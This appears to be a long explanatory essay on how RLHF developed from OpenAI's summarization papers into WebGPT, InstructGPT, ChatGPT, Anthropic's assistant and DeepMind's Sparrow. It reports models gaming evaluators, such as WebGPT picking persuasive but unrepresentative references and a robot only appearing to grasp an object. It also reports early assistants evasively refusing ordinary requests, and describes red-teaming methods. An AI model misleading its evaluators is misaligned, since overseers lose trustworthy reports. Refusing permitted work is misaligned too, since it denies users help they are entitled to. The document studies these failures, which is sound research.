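Nakano and colleagues therefore built a graphical version of the browser with nearly the same information and commands, and had people use it to answer questions. They collected 6,209 demonstrations. Each took about 15 minutes, for a total of more than 1,500 hours. They trained the models on these demonstrations to predict a person's next command. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward model's score for the answers by about 0.13 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons.

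The team then collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and together they took more than twice as long as the demonstrations.

### Checking support instead of truth

In 2020, labelers could check a summary against the Reddit post. Labelers judging an answer about the origin of swear words have no such text, and researching every claim would be slow. Two careful people might also find different sources and reach different conclusions.

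WebGPT's references make judging its answers more like judging a summary. Labelers checked whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, and did no research of their own. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make judgments more accurate and consistent. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as the researchers had agreed on summaries in 2020, although WebGPT's answers were harder to judge than summaries.

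In the full procedure, labelers rated how trustworthy each answer's sources were and marked how well the references supported each claim. They then compared the two answers on several qualities and gave an overall judgment. Most of these steps were optional for 90% of the comparisons, and the team used only the overall judgment for training. The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

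References also create a new way to mislead labelers. Labelers saw only the passages the model had quoted, so an answer could look well supported even if the model had skipped better evidence against it. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards models for picking references that labelers will find convincing, whether or not those references represent the evidence fairly. The simulated robot had misled its evaluators in a similar way, by only appearing to grasp an object.

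The team saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggested debate as one remedy, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim. They also worried that citations make an answer look authoritative, so users may rely on it too much.

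### How good the answers were

The best WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64 selection without reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as evidence that the comparisons were essential, because they would not expect a model that only imitates people to beat them, though they add that it could by making fewer random mistakes.

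WebGPT's answers were preferred to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the team removed all citations and hired new contractors, who received only short instructions. An earlier system had won 23% of such comparisons, though it used much less computation.

The 56% result is more informative, as Nakano and colleagues also argue, because the demonstrators had the same browser and nearly the same goals as the model, and their references let labelers check the facts. Reddit users, by contrast, often want a simple, original explanation, and many ELI5 questions get only a few careless replies.

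The team also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because "I have no comment" counts as true. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when prompted to be careful, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures but fell short of people. The comparison with GPT-3 is slightly uneven because people graded WebGPT's answers, while GPT-3's were graded automatically.

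Some of WebGPT's failures came from bad sources, since an answer can have a reference and still be false. When asked whether you will succeed at something if you dream of doing it and make a wish, WebGPT answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought."

### From one task to almost any request

Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT's methodology "follows that of" the 2019 and 2020 papers. The biggest change was the wider range of tasks, all scored by a single reward model. Summarization, the only task in the 2020 paper, made up 4.2% of the customer prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model. The largest category, at 45.6%, was generating text such as stories, advertisements and emails, followed by open-ended questions and brainstorming.

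OpenAI first had to find suitable prompts. Customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions and instead wrote the beginning of a text for it to continue, such as a list of baby names that stops after "Theo." So OpenAI had labelers make up the first instructions, some based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. It trained an early model on labelers' answers and released it to customers in January 2021. Customers began writing instructions themselves once they had a model that followed them.

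Most of the later prompts came from these customers, who used the model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. A notice told them that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. The team took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer and removed personal information from the training data. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

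The table shows how many training prompts the team used at each stage.

| Stage | Written by labelers | From customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

There are about ten times as many comparisons as prompts, because labelers ranked several outputs for each prompt. The demonstrations are less varied than their number suggests, because labelers often wrote one instruction with several examples, and the software turned it into several training prompts by choosing different examples each time.

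Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, then trained a reward model and ran PPO. The main 2019 summarizer had skipped the first step, and the 2020 team could use summaries that Reddit users had already written. No similar collection covered the full range of customers' requests, so labelers had to write the demonstrations themselves.

The supervised models were another example of the gap between predicting text and pleasing people. After the first pass through the demonstrations, more training made them worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen, but human ratings kept improving. The team trained the final supervised models for 16 passes.

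### Mixing in the original training text

InstructGPT's main technical addition was a term that continues pretraining during reinforcement learning. The full objective is

E[ r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) ] + γ · E[ log π(x) ].

The first part is the penalized reward from 2019, averaged over customers' prompts and the policy's outputs. In the second part, x is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and log π(x) is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. Pretraining raises this same probability. The coefficient γ, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 27.8, controls how much the second part counts. They used eight pretraining passages for every episode of reinforcement learning, or about two million in total.

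They added this term because training on customers' prompts had made the model worse at other tasks, a decline they call an "alignment tax." Developers might avoid a safer model if it were also less capable. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO without pretraining text | PPO with pretraining text |
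|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest next event) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The added term undid most of the damage, but it worked less well when the prompt contained no solved examples. Without such examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, while the two PPO models scored 13.1 and 15.2. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long also lowered its SQuAD and DROP scores to slightly below GPT-3's, even with the pretraining text.

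Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty instead, raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, with GPT-3 as the reference model. The scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty measures drift only on the policy's own answers to customers' prompts, so it has little effect on skills that those prompts rarely use, while the pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

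The KL penalty was still useful for its original purpose. Even when pretraining text was included in training, labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This is direct evidence that the penalty can be necessary for a model of this kind, although Anthropic's team suspected it was unnecessary for theirs.

Adding pretraining text hardly changed labelers' preferences. The main drawback is that this text contains examples of behavior that developers want to remove, so Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering out toxic passages first.

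### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of how to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good set of examples, and they used the reward model's scores to choose the best one.

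Training on academic tasks did not work nearly as well. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public datasets with written instructions. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. Such collections contain many classification and question-answering tasks because a program can easily score them. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while text generation and brainstorming made up 57%.

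The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, so the choice of prompts can't explain much of the difference.

InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summarization (21% of outputs, compared with 41%).

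InstructGPT showed little change in bias from GPT-3. One test compares the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and one that uses "she." Scores range from 0, for a model certain of one version, to 1, for a model with no preference. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When instructed to write respectful and unbiased text, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.696, while GPT-3's rose to 0.796. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in these preferences and thought the instructed model might simply be more certain of its answers, stereotyped or not.

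The results for toxic language depended on the instruction. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and about the same number without that instruction. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better, and the labelers had prioritized helpfulness when comparing outputs for training.

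The new skill extended to other languages, even though at least 96% of the training data was English. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 listed other stories to write. However, InstructGPT often answered in English when the request was in another language.

InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said that some experts believe the sock helps the brain return from its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it made this kind of mistake because too few of the training prompts contained false assumptions. The model also hedged on easy questions, probably because the researchers had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

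### How much came from reinforcement learning

InstructGPT learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning, so the right baseline for judging the reinforcement learning is the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, not GPT-3. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to that model's 73.4% of the time, so the later stages of training made a large difference.

The picture is more mixed for specific qualities. OpenAI published the following results in its January 2022 post, combining models of different sizes.

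| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Outputs suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The whole reduction in made-up information came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then undid part of it. This is true whether the final rate was 17%, as in this table, or 21%, as in the paper. The demonstrations also produced most of the improvement in toxicity and suitability.

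One possible reason for the increase is that the supervised model wrote shorter answers, which gave it fewer chances to make things up. Half of the demonstrations for labeler-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. In a separate test of toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues also suspected the supervised model of giving very short or broken responses. Labelers may prefer a fuller answer with a mistake in it to a very short answer without one.

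TruthfulQA scores followed the opposite pattern. Demonstrations did not raise them, but reinforcement learning nearly doubled them. Ouyang and colleagues' acknowledgments thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that its automatic measures overstated the improvement. The paper describes the gains in human ratings as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

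Even the 73.4% does not measure the effect of PPO alone. The supervised model was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts, most of them written by labelers. The later stages added rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts and another 31,000 prompts for PPO training, mostly or entirely from customers. Some of the gain may come from this extra data, which was also more similar to the test prompts. A fairer comparison would train a supervised model on the best-ranked outputs. Ouyang and colleagues mention this kind of method for future research, but OpenAI was already using something close to it in its product.

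### What customers were actually using

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models its default in January 2022. In a footnote to the announcement, it said customers were getting updated versions, trained on the same human feedback but with a "similar but slightly different" method. Many readers missed the footnote or did not realize how much the method differed.

*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its author's mistaken belief that the default model, text-davinci-002, had gone through RLHF. Comments under the post describe an index of its models that OpenAI later published. According to the index, text-davinci-002 used only supervised fine-tuning, on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI called this method FeedME. The next version, text-davinci-003, used PPO with a reward model, as in the paper.

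FeedME is a little like best-of-n with human judges, followed by training the model to imitate the outputs they chose. It has no reward model whose mistakes it could exploit, and it needs no KL penalty. But it learns only from a fixed set of good outputs, while PPO also learns from the current policy's failures.

Reinforcement learning may still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. When asked which models had written the highly rated outputs, Jan Leike said they were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few outputs from plain pretrained ones. His reply leaves unclear whether any of those models had gone through PPO, but if some had, text-davinci-002 would have learned to imitate their habits.

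A later post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of misleading people between the January announcement and the release of the index in October 2022. One reply argues that OpenAI did not explicitly lie but did little to correct an easy mistake, although some of its researchers did correct it. The footnote supports this milder view. Still, "slightly different" poorly describes leaving out reinforcement learning, and OpenAI added to the confusion by calling both kinds of model InstructGPT.

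So for most of 2022, customers' experience with OpenAI's default models was evidence that demonstrations and human ratings were valuable, but not that PPO was.

### ChatGPT

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did use the full recipe. OpenAI (2022) describes it as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT, trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection. OpenAI started from a newer pretrained model in the GPT-3.5 series.

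The differences in ChatGPT's training data turned a model that answers single requests into one that holds a conversation. For the demonstrations, human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of a dialogue and could use a model's suggestions. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data to dialogue format and mixed it with these dialogues. For the comparisons, trainers talked with the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It trained the model with PPO, using reward models built from these rankings, and repeated the process several times. OpenAI did not say whether it kept the KL penalty or the pretraining text.

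OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more complete, and partly because of over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues had found both problems in their summarizers two years earlier.

ChatGPT also gave plausible but wrong answers. OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. It also said demonstrations were a problem because the best answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what its human author knows. A model that imitates a confident answer without the knowledge behind it may learn to guess. WebGPT's references had given labelers a partial way to check facts, but ChatGPT's training followed InstructGPT, which had no browser.

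OpenAI continued to use both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF in later models. When it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it described them as "traditional methods" and combined them with newer kinds of supervision (OpenAI, 2025).

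## What Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow added

InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first in the training comparisons, and the model followed harmful instructions better than GPT-3 did. Anthropic and DeepMind both paid people to provoke harmful behavior in conversation and trained their assistants on the results. Anthropic let crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, while DeepMind wrote 23 rules and asked raters about each one separately.

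### Helpful, honest and harmless

Anthropic's goals came from Askell and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a real attempt at the task, doesn't waste the user's time and asks questions when a request is unclear. An honest one gives accurate information, admits how uncertain it is and doesn't misrepresent itself. A harmless one isn't offensive or discriminatory, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts.

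The three words cover most of what people want from an assistant, but they don't settle what to do when the goals conflict. Good advice on alarm systems, for example, would be helpful to someone planning a robbery but could lead to harm. Bai and colleagues aimed to test a training method rather than settle such conflicts by definition, and they collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

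Bai and colleagues collected no separate dataset for honesty and addressed it only by telling crowdworkers who judged helpfulness to pick the "more helpful and honest" response. They expected methods other than human feedback to work better for honesty, because many sources of truth don't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Context distillation

A simple way to make a pretrained model act as an assistant is to show it examples. Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt of 14 conversations between a person and an ideal assistant and placed it before the user's message. The model continues the document, and the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say next.

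A long prompt takes up much of the text a model can read at once. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would be a poor substitute, since a model trained on so few examples would mostly learn to reproduce them. Context distillation instead teaches the model how the prompt changes its predictions on *other* text. At each position, the loss is a KL divergence,

loss = Σ_j p₀(j | C, x) · log[ p₀(j | C, x) / p(j | x) ],

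where C is the prompt, x is the text so far, j runs over the possible next tokens, p₀ is the original model and p is the one in training. The loss is zero when the new model, without the prompt, makes the same predictions as the original model with it.

For the 2022 assistant, half of the text came from the pretraining data, and the other half was Stack Exchange questions and their top-rated answers, formatted as conversations. Bai and colleagues ran a 52-billion-parameter model on the prompt followed by each text and saved the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at every position, with a 51st category for all other tokens. They then trained models of all sizes to match these probabilities on 350 million tokens. The smaller models therefore learned from a much larger model's predictions as well as from the prompt.

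Distilling the prompt into the model seems to lose very little. When Askell and colleagues had people compare the distilled model with one that still had the full prompt, people preferred the prompted model only about 53% of the time.

This step took the place of InstructGPT's demonstrations, which covered nearly 13,000 prompts. Bai and colleagues describe it as much closer to prompting than to supervised fine-tuning. That seems right, because the model was trained to match another model's predictions rather than the human-written Stack Exchange answers themselves. The approach depends on a pretrained model already being able to write like a polite helper. It would not have worked for WebGPT, because no model's pretraining data included its browser commands.

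### A choice at every turn

Crowdworkers talked with Anthropic's assistant in a chat window and could ask for help with any task that involved only text. After each message, they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The data therefore includes follow-up questions and corrections, which the 2020 summarization task did not allow. The reward models were slightly more accurate on the first turn than on later turns, where their accuracy hardly changed as the conversation got longer.

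The harmlessness data came from red-teaming, in which crowdworkers deliberately tried to draw harmful responses from the assistant, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery. At each turn they picked the *more harmful* of the two responses, and Anthropic trained the reward model to score the other one higher. Anthropic warned the crowdworkers that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

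Picking the more harmful response let crowdworkers steer a conversation as far toward harm as they could. The task was also easier to understand. In early trials, some crowdworkers got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful responses and reward the less harmful one at the same time.

Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons in three sets, depending on which models wrote the responses.

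| Models in the chat window | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n, usually with 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models from the weekly training rounds | 22,000 | 0 |

Nearly all of the harmlessness data comes from the weakest assistant rather than the later, better ones, so the reward model was trained on few examples of how a capable assistant handles a hostile user.

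For reinforcement learning, the team used 137,000 prompts from the first two sets and another 369,000 that a language model had written. They showed the model about ten good queries from people and had it write more. Training progressed about as fast on the machine-written prompts as on the human ones. This is useful because prompts are then almost free and only the comparisons cost money.

### Why the two goals conflicted

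To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share of helpfulness data from none to all in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance (50%) on the other, so it had learned something wrong for the other goal. Detail usually helps an answer win a helpfulness comparison, for example, but it makes an answer about how to rob a bank more harmful.

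Mixing the two datasets fixed most of this, especially for large models. Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model in effect first classifies the request, then scores the response by the standard that applies. Larger models distinguish the requests better, so the exact proportions of the mixture affect them less. When the team weighted harmlessness errors ten times as heavily, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

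The policies, early assistants that recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure, were harder to fix than the reward models. Their harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Refusing is easier to learn than helping, which requires the ability to do the task. A policy only has to recognize that a request is suspicious, and a response like "I can't answer that" gets an excellent harmlessness score on almost any red-teaming prompt.

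More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have helped much. People always continued from the worse response, so every conversation got worse, and beyond the first turn the reward model's training data rarely included a good reply to a harmful request. The model learned what an assistant should avoid but not what it should do instead. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They advised other developers to have people pick the better response, and in the meantime trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

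The final assistant still has traces of the problem. When asked who the most beautiful person is, it apologizes and says it has no criteria for deciding. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it first says it has no opinion, then answers yes, under US law.

Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness must be real, since any useful answer to certain requests does damage. Crowdworkers judging only helpfulness also preferred assistants trained only for helpfulness, and those assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. But someone who says they are annoyed with their job can be given a useful answer that does no damage, so the therapy advice looks like a result of how Anthropic collected the data.

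The team also tested a way to catch harmful requests without using harmlessness data. They recorded the network's internal activations on helpfulness prompts and measured how far a new prompt's activations lay from these. With the 52-billion-parameter model, a harmful prompt was farther away than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful prompts raised this to 94%. Such a filter can only reject unusual requests, though, and these are often harmless.

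### The effect on other skills

Bai and colleagues tested their models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, commonsense reasoning and predicting how a text continues. When the prompt contained no solved examples, preference training lowered the average scores of small models but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With solved examples in the prompt, the large models did about as well as before training. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was the only benchmark on which the large models got worse. Many people had expected this kind of training to make models less capable, as it had with InstructGPT before OpenAI mixed in pretraining text.

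Programming followed the same pattern. The team gave models already trained on Python code the usual training on conversations, which contained hardly any code. The largest model then solved modestly more programming problems than before, but putting a couple of examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

Anthropic mixed no pretraining text into its reinforcement learning and still saw no general loss, which seems to contradict OpenAI's results. But the two companies tested mostly different skills. InstructGPT lost most on translation and on finding answers in a passage, and Anthropic's seven benchmarks test neither. On HellaSwag, which both used, InstructGPT lost about three points without the pretraining text, while Anthropic's large models gained. The base models, prompts and training settings also differed. Anthropic's results show that large models can avoid the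 loss, but not that they always do.

The small models may also look worse than they should. Almost all of the comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on little text like the smaller models' responses. Either way, small-scale experiments could have been misleading, because a researcher who had tested only models under about 10 billion parameters would have concluded that the method damages a model's abilities.

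Bai and colleagues also checked whether one reward model could learn a specialized skill alongside the general ones. They rewrote the 2020 summary comparisons as conversations, in which a person asks for a summary and the assistant writes it, and mixed them with their own data. Large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. So helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness but apparently not with summarizing. The team did not train a policy on the mixture.

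Training made large models somewhat more honest, as measured by TruthfulQA, and the effect grew with model size. But adding 50 solved examples to the prompt of a model without this training helped more than twice as much. Bai and colleagues point out that a model that really understood what its users wanted shouldn't need the examples.

### A comparison with hired writers

Anthropic also hired professional writers through Upwork to write ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The team then removed the last response from each conversation and had the assistant write its own. To avoid picking flattering samples, they generated 17 responses and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's response to the writer's 56% of the time, or 57% according to the paper's introduction. For the assistant trained only on helpfulness, the figure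 was 51%.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, as Bai and colleagues themselves pointed out. They thought many of the writers' questions were "softball questions" that people wouldn't need an assistant for. One question asked for everything about fracking. The writer replied in two sentences, with an arguably misleading statistic, while the assistant gave a longer and more balanced overview. It is not surprising that crowdworkers preferred the overview.

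Another question asks where the word "gaol" comes from. Both answers trace it through Old French to Medieval Latin, but the assistant's contains small errors that few readers would notice without a reference book. Crowdworkers can't penalize errors they don't notice, so their ratings don't train the reward model to penalize them either. When asked whether five is greater than seven, the same assistant said yes. A researcher objected that seven is five plus two, and the assistant contradicted itself while defending its answer.

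### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind divided the question of harm into separate rules for Sparrow. They prohibit, among other things, threats, hateful or insulting comments, stereotypes, medical advice and claiming to be a person. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the team drew on expert advice and existing research on harmful language. Each rule is a short sentence in ordinary English, so a rater can apply it without a long manual.

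DeepMind asked each participant to make Sparrow break one specific rule, a narrower target than in Anthropic's red-teaming. Raters then judged whether Sparrow had broken that rule, rather than whether the conversation was harmful in general. Sparrow rarely breaks rules in ordinary conversation, so without deliberate probing, people would have to read a great many conversations to find enough violations to learn from. Naming the rule also lets developers collect more data on the rules Sparrow often breaks. For example, if it often gives medical advice, they can ask for more conversations about illnesses.

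DeepMind used the judgments to train a rule model, separate from the reward model that predicts which response people prefer. The rule model takes the dialogue and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow has broken the rule. One network handles all 23 rules, so what it learns about insults can help it with hateful comments, and it needs fewer examples per rule than 23 separate classifiers would. Because the rule is part of the input, developers could also write a new one and get an estimate right away, but the estimate might not be accurate until the model had been trained on examples.

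Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so Glaese and colleagues normalized the two models' scores, which were on different scales, and added them. Suppose preference scores typically differ by 2 points between responses, while the rule model's estimates differ by 0.1. Without normalization, the rules would barely affect the total. Dividing each score by its typical spread makes an unusually safe response count about as much as an unusually popular one.

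A sum also means the rules aren't absolute. If raters like an answer well enough, its preference score can make up for a probable violation. Rejecting every response that might break a rule could bring back the evasiveness Anthropic had run into, because the rule model makes mistakes.

In DeepMind's examples, Sparrow follows its rules without ending the conversation. When a user asks how to hotwire a car, it says it was trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law, and offers to talk about something else. In a conversation about the International Space Station, a user asks whether Sparrow would go there, and it replies that it is a computer program and can't go anywhere.

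### Search results and simulated conversations

Like WebGPT, Sparrow can show where its claims come from, but it doesn't navigate a browser. It writes a search query, gets text from Google's results and uses that text to answer. Raters compared responses with and without this evidence and chose the one they liked best. The reward model therefore learned both which evidence is good and when it is worth including, so nobody had to write rules for which messages need a source, such as a question about history but not a greeting.

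Sparrow's training also used conversations with no human participants. The policy wrote a reply, then wrote the user's next message, then answered that, and each new turn gave it another situation to practice on. Anthropic's machine-written prompts served a similar purpose, but Sparrow's simulated users could react to what the assistant had just said, so training covered longer exchanges. This kind of self-play is limited by what the model has learned about users, so human participants have to supply the tricks a model would not produce.

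### How well Sparrow followed its rules

Participants who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind, the original dialogue model, which was only prompted, broke the rules roughly three times as often. The 8% figure doesn't measure how often Sparrow would break rules in ordinary use, where few people try to trick it. Attackers with more skill or time might also succeed more often, since the participants weren't experts and each had a limited time to try.

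The average also hides big differences between rules, and stereotypes and medical advice remained weak spots. Helpfulness can conflict with the rule on medical advice, because someone who describes a symptom usually wants to know what to do about it, and a rater choosing the best answer may well pick the one that tells them. Stereotypes are difficult because whether a remark about a group is a harmful generalization can depend on the context and the reader, whereas a threat is easy to recognize from its wording.

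Raters found 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence plausible and supported, but those answers were not necessarily true, since raters could accept an answer that matched an incorrect search result. DeepMind acknowledges that Sparrow still sometimes made up facts or went off topic.

Following rules also did nothing to prevent distributional bias, which shows up only across many responses, and Glaese and colleagues found that their training could make it worse. If a model nearly always makes the doctor in a story a man, no single story breaks a rule against stereotypes. Raters who see one conversation at a time can't detect the pattern, and neither can a rule model trained on their judgments.

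Anthropic's results suggest how this kind of bias might grow. Bai and colleagues found that their assistant's gender biases closely tracked those of the underlying language model, and looked much like that model's biases at a lower temperature. If a model writes "he" for a certain occupation 70% of the time and "she" 30%, halving the temperature changes the split to about 84% and 16%. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied in a similar way, so it could turn a moderate tendency into a strong one even if the reward model is neutral. This mechanism is plausible, but neither team demonstrated it for Sparrow.

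### One broad judgment or many narrow ones

Anthropic's broad question needs no list, so a crowdworker can object to something that nobody at the company had thought of. It is also cheap, since people need little training to say which of two replies is worse. But a comparison doesn't record why a reply is worse. When Anthropic's policies became evasive, the researchers had to work out the cause from the distributions of scores. If the crowdworkers had judged evasiveness separately, the problem would have been obvious much sooner.

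Sparrow's narrow questions supply that kind of detail, and two people are more likely to answer them the same way, because "did it claim to be human?" depends less on taste than "is it harmful?" But harms outside the list aren't penalized unless people dislike them enough to choose another response. A longer list would cover more, but every rule needs its own probing conversations, and the rules may conflict with each other. DeepMind called its list preliminary and wanted ethicists, policy makers and affected groups to help improve it.

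Nobody ran the two methods on the same model, so the published results can't show which is better. The 8% applies only to DeepMind's rules and participants, and Anthropic reported harmlessness as a ranking of its own models. Continuing from the worse response caused much of Anthropic's trouble, but Anthropic could have kept its single broad question and had people choose the better response instead.

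The methods also overlap more than this contrast implies. Sparrow's raters still made one broad choice about which response they preferred, and Sparrow split only the question of harm into separate rules. Anthropic moved toward written standards within months, with the principles of Constitutional AI.

### Written rules in current models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates rules that no user or developer can override from defaults that they can change. Sparrow's rules had no such levels. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) had already described a way to train on written rules. A reasoning model learns the text of the safety rules and works out how they apply before it answers, and a second model with access to the same text scores the result. The second model does much the same job as Sparrow's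 rule model, but the policy also learns the text of the rules, whereas the rules affected Sparrow only through its reward.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on rules. It has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone build biological weapons, and otherwise explains Anthropic's reasons and leaves the decision to the model's judgment. Anthropic argues that a rigid rule can teach a model something broader than intended. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

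## How far the later assistants descend from the two papers

The four later assistants clearly descend from the two OpenAI papers. They kept much of the papers' method, their developers cited the 2020 paper for particular steps, and each team included at least one author of the 2019 paper. It is much harder to say whether they depended on the papers, because the method also had other sources and other groups were working on similar ideas.

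### What each system kept

The table below covers each system's main model. It compares the 2020 paper with the 2019 paper, and the four later systems with the 2020 paper. "Altered" includes additions.

| System | Reward model from comparisons | Form of the loss | KL penalty and reference model | Optimizer | Supervised start | Timing of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | Yes | Softmax over four outputs | Model before reinforcement learning | PPO | None for summaries; books for stories | During training for summaries |
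| 2020 paper | Unchanged | Altered: two outputs | Altered: supervised summarizer | Unchanged | Altered: human-written summaries | Altered: large batches between runs |
| WebGPT | Unchanged | Altered: ties allowed | Unchanged: supervised model, but only in PPO runs | Dropped: best-of-64 instead | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Unchanged | Altered: all pairs from a ranking | Unchanged: supervised model | Altered: PPO plus pretraining text | Unchanged | Unchanged |
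| Anthropic's assistant | Unchanged | Unchanged | Altered: context-distilled model, very weak penalty | Unchanged | Dropped: context distillation instead | Altered: weekly rounds added |
| Sparrow | Altered: separate rule model added | Altered: several outputs and a distractor | Altered: pretrained Chinchilla | Dropped: A2C instead | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Every team used a learned reward and a KL penalty, but not every team kept PPO. OpenAI's two assistants each kept four of the six elements from 2020, Anthropic's kept three, and Sparrow kept two. This count is crude because a small change to the loss counts as much as a new optimizer.

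OpenAI switched to a supervised reference model in 2020, but Sparrow apparently did not. Sparrow's policy started from a supervised model, while a diagram by Glaese and colleagues shows the reference model with the parameters of pretrained Chinchilla. If the diagram is accurate, the policy already differed from the reference model before reinforcement learning began.

### Where the later papers cite the earlier ones

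Bai and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning as "following the approach outlined in" the 2020 paper. They also cite it for the KL penalty, and again for using the reward model's raw score as the reward. They saw "no good reason" for using the raw score and thought that penalizing bad behavior more heavily might work better, but they kept it for simplicity because earlier work had used it.

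That admission is some of the best evidence of copying, because two teams working separately are less likely to make the same arbitrary choice than to arrive at the same good idea. Still, the raw score is the obvious default, so another team might have chosen it without reading the paper.

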